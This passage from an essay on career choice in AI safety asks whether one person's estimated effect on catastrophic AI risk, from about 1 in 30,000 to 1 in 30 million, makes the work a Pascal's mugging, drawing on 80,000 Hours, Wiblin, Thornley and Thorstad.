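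The formula treats the newcomer as a net addition to the workforce. Someone who takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled adds much less, unless that candidate goes on to do something just as useful. METR's backlog suggests that an equally good candidate usually isn't available there, at least for engineering jobs.

Personal fit widens the range further. Suppose one person in a hundred achieves 100 times as much as each of the others. The proportion is invented, but the multiple is the upper end of 80,000 Hours' range for top performers. The average is then about twice the median, so if the average newcomer reduces the risk by 1 in 3 million, a typical one reduces it by 1 in 6 million and a top performer by 1 in 60,000. The average is the right estimate for somebody who has no idea where they will fall, but most people have some idea, and most will be below it.

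It is less clear how much of this range is open to a given person. A commenter on Kwa's post doubted that one person's fit for different kinds of work could vary by as much as a factor of 100. The commenter pointed out that a researcher may be 100 times as productive as a colleague without being 100 times better suited to that field than to another. The second ratio is the relevant one for someone choosing between careers.

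### Todd's view in 2026

Donations for AI safety have grown by more than the hundredfold that Todd said in 2017 might change the organization's priorities. The number of people working on it has grown less, from fewer than 100, by Wiblin's count, to a few thousand. On the assumptions used above, the amount by which one more person reduces the risk has fallen about tenfold since 2017, from 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 3 million. The growth in headcount alone would have reduced it at least thirtyfold, but the organization also raised its estimate of the risk.

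Measuring the field by its money makes one person's estimated effect fall more steeply. The framework counts $100,000 a year as one full-time worker, so the $1.85 billion in donations expected for 2026 would count as 18,500 people. One more person would then reduce the risk by about 1 in 18 million. This is probably too pessimistic, because the total includes money for other catastrophic risks, and people are now the scarcer resource if funds have grown faster than staff. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that good organizations can raise a lot of money quite quickly.

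In the same interview, Todd said that as more people join a field, the problem becomes less neglected, and it starts to make sense for someone who wants to have the most impact to move on to something stranger, such as the treatment of digital minds or the governance of space. But he still ranked losing control of AI first, because only 1,000 or 2,000 people work on it full-time, while between 100,000 and a million work on making AI more capable. He estimated that only tens of people work on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. If two problems were equally risky and equally solvable, a newcomer to a field of 30 would achieve a hundred times as much as a newcomer to a field of 3,000.

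Todd's May 2026 article neither repeats the estimate of 1,000 lives per career nor gives a new one. Todd equates a 1% cut in the chance of everyone dying with saving 80 million lives, which is correct only if he means a percentage point. He says that someone who switches to AI risk now could be among the first 10,000 people working on it. If those 10,000 people together reduced the risk by one percentage point, each would save 8,000 lives and reduce the risk by 1 in a million, but he doesn't claim that they would. He also suggests that work on AI risks is plausibly 100 times as impactful as work on global health. That ratio can't be converted into a change in risk, because it depends on how much weight is given to future generations.

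Todd's advice also assumes a much shorter period of work than it did in 2017. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people should plan for the years in which they can do the most good, probably the next five or ten, instead of a 40-year career. Training can still be worthwhile over that period, since a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in about five years. Todd gave no figure in that conversation for one person's effect on the risk. He told Qureshi, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours' podcast the same month, that nobody can guarantee a good outcome, but that people can do a lot at the margin to make one "significantly more likely".

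## Is a chance that small Pascalian?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to oblige someone to hand over money. *Pascal’s mugging*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and a 2009 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a far larger reward. Suppose the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, and Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he can deliver. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal becomes more skeptical, the mugger can raise the offer.

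Critics say that 80,000 Hours asks for a whole career on similar terms. They can make this objection even if they accept that a catastrophe is quite likely. Suppose the risk is 10%, and one more person reduces it by 1 in 3 million. There is a 90% chance that humanity avoids catastrophe without that person's help, and an almost exactly 10% chance that catastrophe happens despite it. The career changes the outcome in only one case in 3 million. The same person could instead donate enough to save a few hundred lives, and be much more confident of helping somebody.

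Pointing out that catastrophe is likely doesn't answer this objection, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) explained in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but whether to pay depends on the probability that paying makes a difference, and the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

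### How has 80,000 Hours replied?

Wiblin (2012) gave the earliest reply in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*. Few people object to voting or political campaigning, although one person is very unlikely to change the result. Wiblin argued that expected value can likewise justify a career spent reducing existential risk.

Wiblin later put numbers on the argument in a forum post written in a personal capacity. Someone working on AI safety might believe there is a 10% chance that humanity will create a superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance that people can solve the safety problem by working on it harder and earlier. They might also believe that five suitable people who started immediately and continued throughout their careers would raise the odds of a solution by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. On these assumptions,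 the team has a 0.03% chance of making the difference (10% × 0.3%), and each member's share is 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000. Wiblin thought this was plausible because five people would have increased the effort at the time by 20%.

This calculation includes no astronomical payoff. Wiblin accepted that readers might find the numbers far too optimistic, doubt whether current work does more good than harm, or prefer to wait. Those are disagreements about evidence, and he complained that people used the word "mugging" to avoid having them. The 1 in 17,000 figure looks high today, now that many more people work on the problem. But a chance 180 times lower, 1 in 3 million, would still be about 3 billion times the chance that the mugger keeps his promise.

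Commenters replied that some prominent advocates do make the argument Wiblin disowned. Bostrom once calculated that if there is even a 1% chance of a future with trillions of digital minds, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion lives. That is a 1 in 100 quintillion chance, 10,000 times smaller than the one Pascal gave the mugger. The objection is strong against this version of the argument.

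In its 2017 article, 80,000 Hours defended long shots in general, arguing that a small chance of success is worth taking if the potential benefit is large enough. It cited "hits-based giving", in which a foundation accepts that many grants will fail because a few may succeed spectacularly. The analogy is imperfect because a foundation can make hundreds of bets and see whether some pay off, while a person has only one career and may never find out whether it helped to prevent a catastrophe. The principle also sets no minimum probability, so anyone who applied it literally would hand over the wallet whenever the mugger promised a large enough benefit. 80,000 Hours avoids this conclusion only because it thinks the chance of progress is reasonable. It advised readers who were much more pessimistic to consider conventional problems such as global health.

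Hilton's 2022 profile listed Pascal's mugging among the objections to which 80,000 Hours thought there were strong responses. The 2025 profile answers ten objections, but Pascal's mugging isn't one of them. One of two passages that come close to addressing it discusses Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who doubt that AI systems will seek power but still put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at roughly 1%. 80,000 Hours comments that anyone whose plane had a 1 in 100 chance of crashing would want people working to make it safer.

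That comparison is about the probability of catastrophe, so it has the weakness Thornley identified. It shows that somebody should be repairing the plane, but if 3,000 mechanics are already working on it, a passenger deciding whether to join them also needs to know how much one more mechanic would add.

The other passage addresses people who think the risk is serious but doubt that more research or policy work will reduce it. 80,000 Hours replies that, given the stakes, it could make sense for many more people to work on the problem even if success is unlikely. It says someone would have to think the risks extremely hard to reduce before concluding that it was better to let them play out. This reply is more relevant, but it makes the alternative sound like doing nothing. A person who turns down a career in AI safety can do other useful work, so the chance of success has to be high enough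 to compete with that.

Thornley thinks an individual's chance is large enough, arguing that the outcome is still undecided and that any reader is at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This shows that one person could influence events, but not how often anyone succeeds, and people who want the opposite policy are just as close to the same leaders. The per-person estimates that follow from 80,000 Hours' figures are better evidence, though very rough, and range from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 30 million.

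### Small chances in ordinary life

People act on chances this small in other fields without seeming irrational. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2023) gives examples from aviation safety and voting, where the chances can be near one in a million. A single protester is also unlikely to determine whether a protest succeeds, and a single vegan is unlikely to cause a farm to produce less. Lewis doubts that Pascal's mugging shows any of these people to be irrational.

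The examples show that a chance of one in a million isn't too small to matter, but they are less useful for deciding whether to spend a career on such a chance. Voting takes about an hour, and voters have other reasons to turn out, such as a sense of duty or a wish to increase the winner's margin. Aviation engineers spend careers on small risks, but planes fly so often that the benefits become nearly certain, whereas an AI catastrophe would happen at most once. A change that lowers the chance of a crash by 1 in 10 million per flight will prevent three crashes, on average, over 30 million flights, and investigators can check the accident record to see whether it worked.

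Lewis's example of asteroid defense is closer, because it also concerns a single catastrophe. The chance that a "planet killer" will hit the Earth is between about 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million per century. Even a perfect defense could reduce the risk of extinction by no more than that, so if 1,000 people shared the work equally, each would have at best a 1 in 1 billion chance of saving humanity this century. Few people consider this work foolish. But asteroid defense also protects against smaller objects, which hit the Earth more often. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid a kilometer wide at 1 in 5,000 per century. Governments would have reason to look for these even if a planet killer were impossible.

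### Adding up the contributions

Another reply is that many small contributions add up to a large one. Suppose again that 10,000 people would together reduce existential risk by one percentage point, so that each has a 1 in a million chance of making the difference. If they all ignore chances below 1 in 100,000, they will all choose other careers, and existential risk will stay one percentage point higher than it could have been. A government that could achieve the same reduction with a single program would be unlikely to dismiss it as Pascalian.

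The same reasoning works within one person's career. If a 1 in a million chance is spread evenly over 80,000 working hours, each hour has a 1 in 80 billion chance of making the difference. Someone who ignored every chance below 1 in a billion would approve of the career as a whole but refuse to work any single hour of it. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that in any large effort that must either succeed or fail, each unit of work has only a small chance of making the difference. In his view, the reasoning becomes Pascalian only if the whole effort has a tiny chance of success.

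The person choosing a career still controls only one ten-thousandth of this effort, and the other 9,999 people don't raise that person's own chance above 1 in a million. Adding up everyone's contributions shows that treating this chance as zero is a mistake, but the person has to compare it with what they could achieve elsewhere.

Someone might also want to be reasonably sure of making a difference, and so prefer saving a few hundred lives to a 1 in 3 million chance of saving 8 billion. That preference is consistent, but it is about the helper's own role in the outcome, and the people at risk have no obvious reason to share it. If 10,000 helpers acted on it, they would save a few million lives in total instead of an expected 27 million.

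Contributions also don't add up to a large chance of success if they all depend on the same unlikely fact. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks Pascal to buy him a pint of beer. He says the brewery also develops vaccines, and that without another £2 for its electricity bill, it won't finish one in time to save humanity from a coming plague. This story involves no magic, but it still feels like a mugging. If 10,000 customers each bought a pint, they would be hardly more likely to save humanity than one customer, because the story is almost certainly false, in which case their money would achieve nothing.

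AI safety has features of both cases. Researchers can make separate contributions, for instance by testing different methods or drafting different laws. But all their work depends on some of the same conditions, such as the danger being real but avoidable, and AI companies using what the researchers discover. If those conditions had only a one in a billion chance of holding, even 10,000 careers together would be a Pascalian bet. The published estimates are far less pessimistic. On the assumptions behind the figure of 1 in 3 million, another 3,000 people would reduce the risk by 1 in 1,000.

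### Where could a cutoff lie?

Some philosophers have proposed ignoring probabilities below a fixed threshold, which would justify refusing the mugger. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such a man doesn't worry about dying before tomorrow. More recently, Bradley Monton proposed about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The per-person estimates for AI all fall between these two thresholds, so only Buffon's would exclude them.

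Buffon's threshold is hard to accept for decisions that affect many people. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of being in a plane crash at about 1 in 5 million per flight, so an airline that followed Buffon could ignore crashes. Any fixed threshold also leads to different answers depending on how someone divides the possibilities. A person facing 10,000 independent dangers, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, has almost a 10% chance of suffering at least one. If they applied Buffon's rule to each danger separately, they would ignore them all.

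*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests a practical limit based on how well people reason: those who have learned to think with numbers can handle probabilities of 1 in 100, and even 1 in 10,000, but are likely to confuse themselves at around 1 in a billion. This is a good reason to distrust a tiny probability that someone has guessed directly, but it applies less to one calculated from more familiar quantities. For example, people can trust that the chance of getting 30 heads in a row from a fair coin is about 1 in a billion without having an intuition for that number. The estimate of 1 in 3 million is also calculated, and although its inputs could be badly wrong, people can use evidence to debate them.

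The same essay makes an older objection to Pascal's original wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to justify belief in God. There might equally be a god who punishes believers and rewards skeptics. Without evidence for one god over the other, the two possibilities cancel out. Safety work has a similar problem if, as Sjlver feared, it could also make a catastrophe more likely. A career with a 5 in 10 million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 4 in 10 million chance of causing one reduces the risk by only 1 in 10 million. If the two chances were reversed, the career would increase the risk by the same amount.

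A better rule than a fixed threshold may be to ignore a small chance when no evidence makes it more likely than its opposite. Under this rule, Pascal could refuse the mugger, since paying might just as easily annoy someone with the same powers. An astronomer who tracks asteroids could keep working even with a 1 in a billion chance of preventing a collision, because the work is clearly more likely to prevent one than to cause one. AI safety work passes this test more easily in some areas than in others. A researcher whose methods also make AI more capable has more reason to doubt that their work reduces risk overall than one who tests whether a system is dangerous.

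If a fixed threshold has any use, it makes more sense to apply it to the combined effort than to each person. But that requires a rule for whose efforts to combine, or a mugger could pass the threshold by joining a large enough group. A reasonable condition is that each additional member raises the group's chance of success. Safety researchers plausibly meet this condition, unlike customers buying pints.

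### How much depends on future generations?

The mugger's trick works only because there is no limit to what he can offer. For someone who counts only people alive today, the stakes are limited, because a career can save at most about 8 billion lives. If a donor could save about 330 lives over a career, then work on AI has to reduce the risk by at least 1 in 24 million to save as many. An estimate of 1 in 3 million meets this threshold, and one of 1 in 30 million falls just short. Someone who reasons this way would turn down the work long before the chance became as small as the mugger's.

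Including future generations makes the limit much higher. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2017 that this makes the stakes "millions of times higher", and quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live over the next 10 million years, which is only about 60,000 times the present population. Sagan called extinction a million times worse than nuclear wars that kill hundreds of millions of people, a much smaller number than everyone alive today.

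The philosopher David Thorstad argues that calculations of this kind make basic mistakes. One is to assume that surviving the present danger would secure humanity's whole potential future, even though it would still face risks in every later century. If the risk of extinction stays at r per century, humanity will last for 1/r more centuries on average. At 10%, that is ten centuries, compared with the 100,000 in Sagan's estimate. Eliminating this century's risk then adds r × 1/r, or one century's worth of people. The value of r doesn't affect the result because a higher risk makes extinction more likely this century but also shortens the future that would be saved. Cutting this century's risk by a hundredth adds a hundredth of a century's worth of people.

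Thorstad also objects that these calculations tend to assume very large future populations, when birth rates may cause the population to shrink. The main way to defend an astronomical value is to argue that the present danger is temporary. 80,000 Hours describes this as plausibly the most dangerous period in history, and the danger might pass if, for example, people learned to build powerful AI safely and then used it to control other threats. But the risk would have to fall very far and stay low. Toby Ord puts the total natural risk, from supervolcanoes and similar events, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Even if people eliminated every risk they create, that natural risk would limit humanity to another million years on average, a tenth of the period Sagan considered.

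The table below shows the smallest chance that would match the donor's 330 lives under each assumption. The figures are this report's own calculations. The last three rows count only future people, at 5 billion per century, as Sagan's estimate implies.

| Assumption | People at stake | Smallest chance that matches 330 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 8 billion | 1 in 24 million |
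| The risk stays at 10% per century | 50 billion | 1 in 150 million |
| Only Ord's natural risk remains | 50 trillion | 1 in 150 billion |
| Humanity lasts 10 million years | 500 trillion | 1 in 1.5 trillion |

For a reader who accepts 1 in 3 million, present lives are therefore enough to justify the career, and future generations make little difference to the choice. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in a billion can justify it only by counting future generations and assuming that humanity will become much safer and stay that way for a very long time. It is also hard to see what evidence could distinguish a chance that small from zero, or from a similar chance of doing harm.
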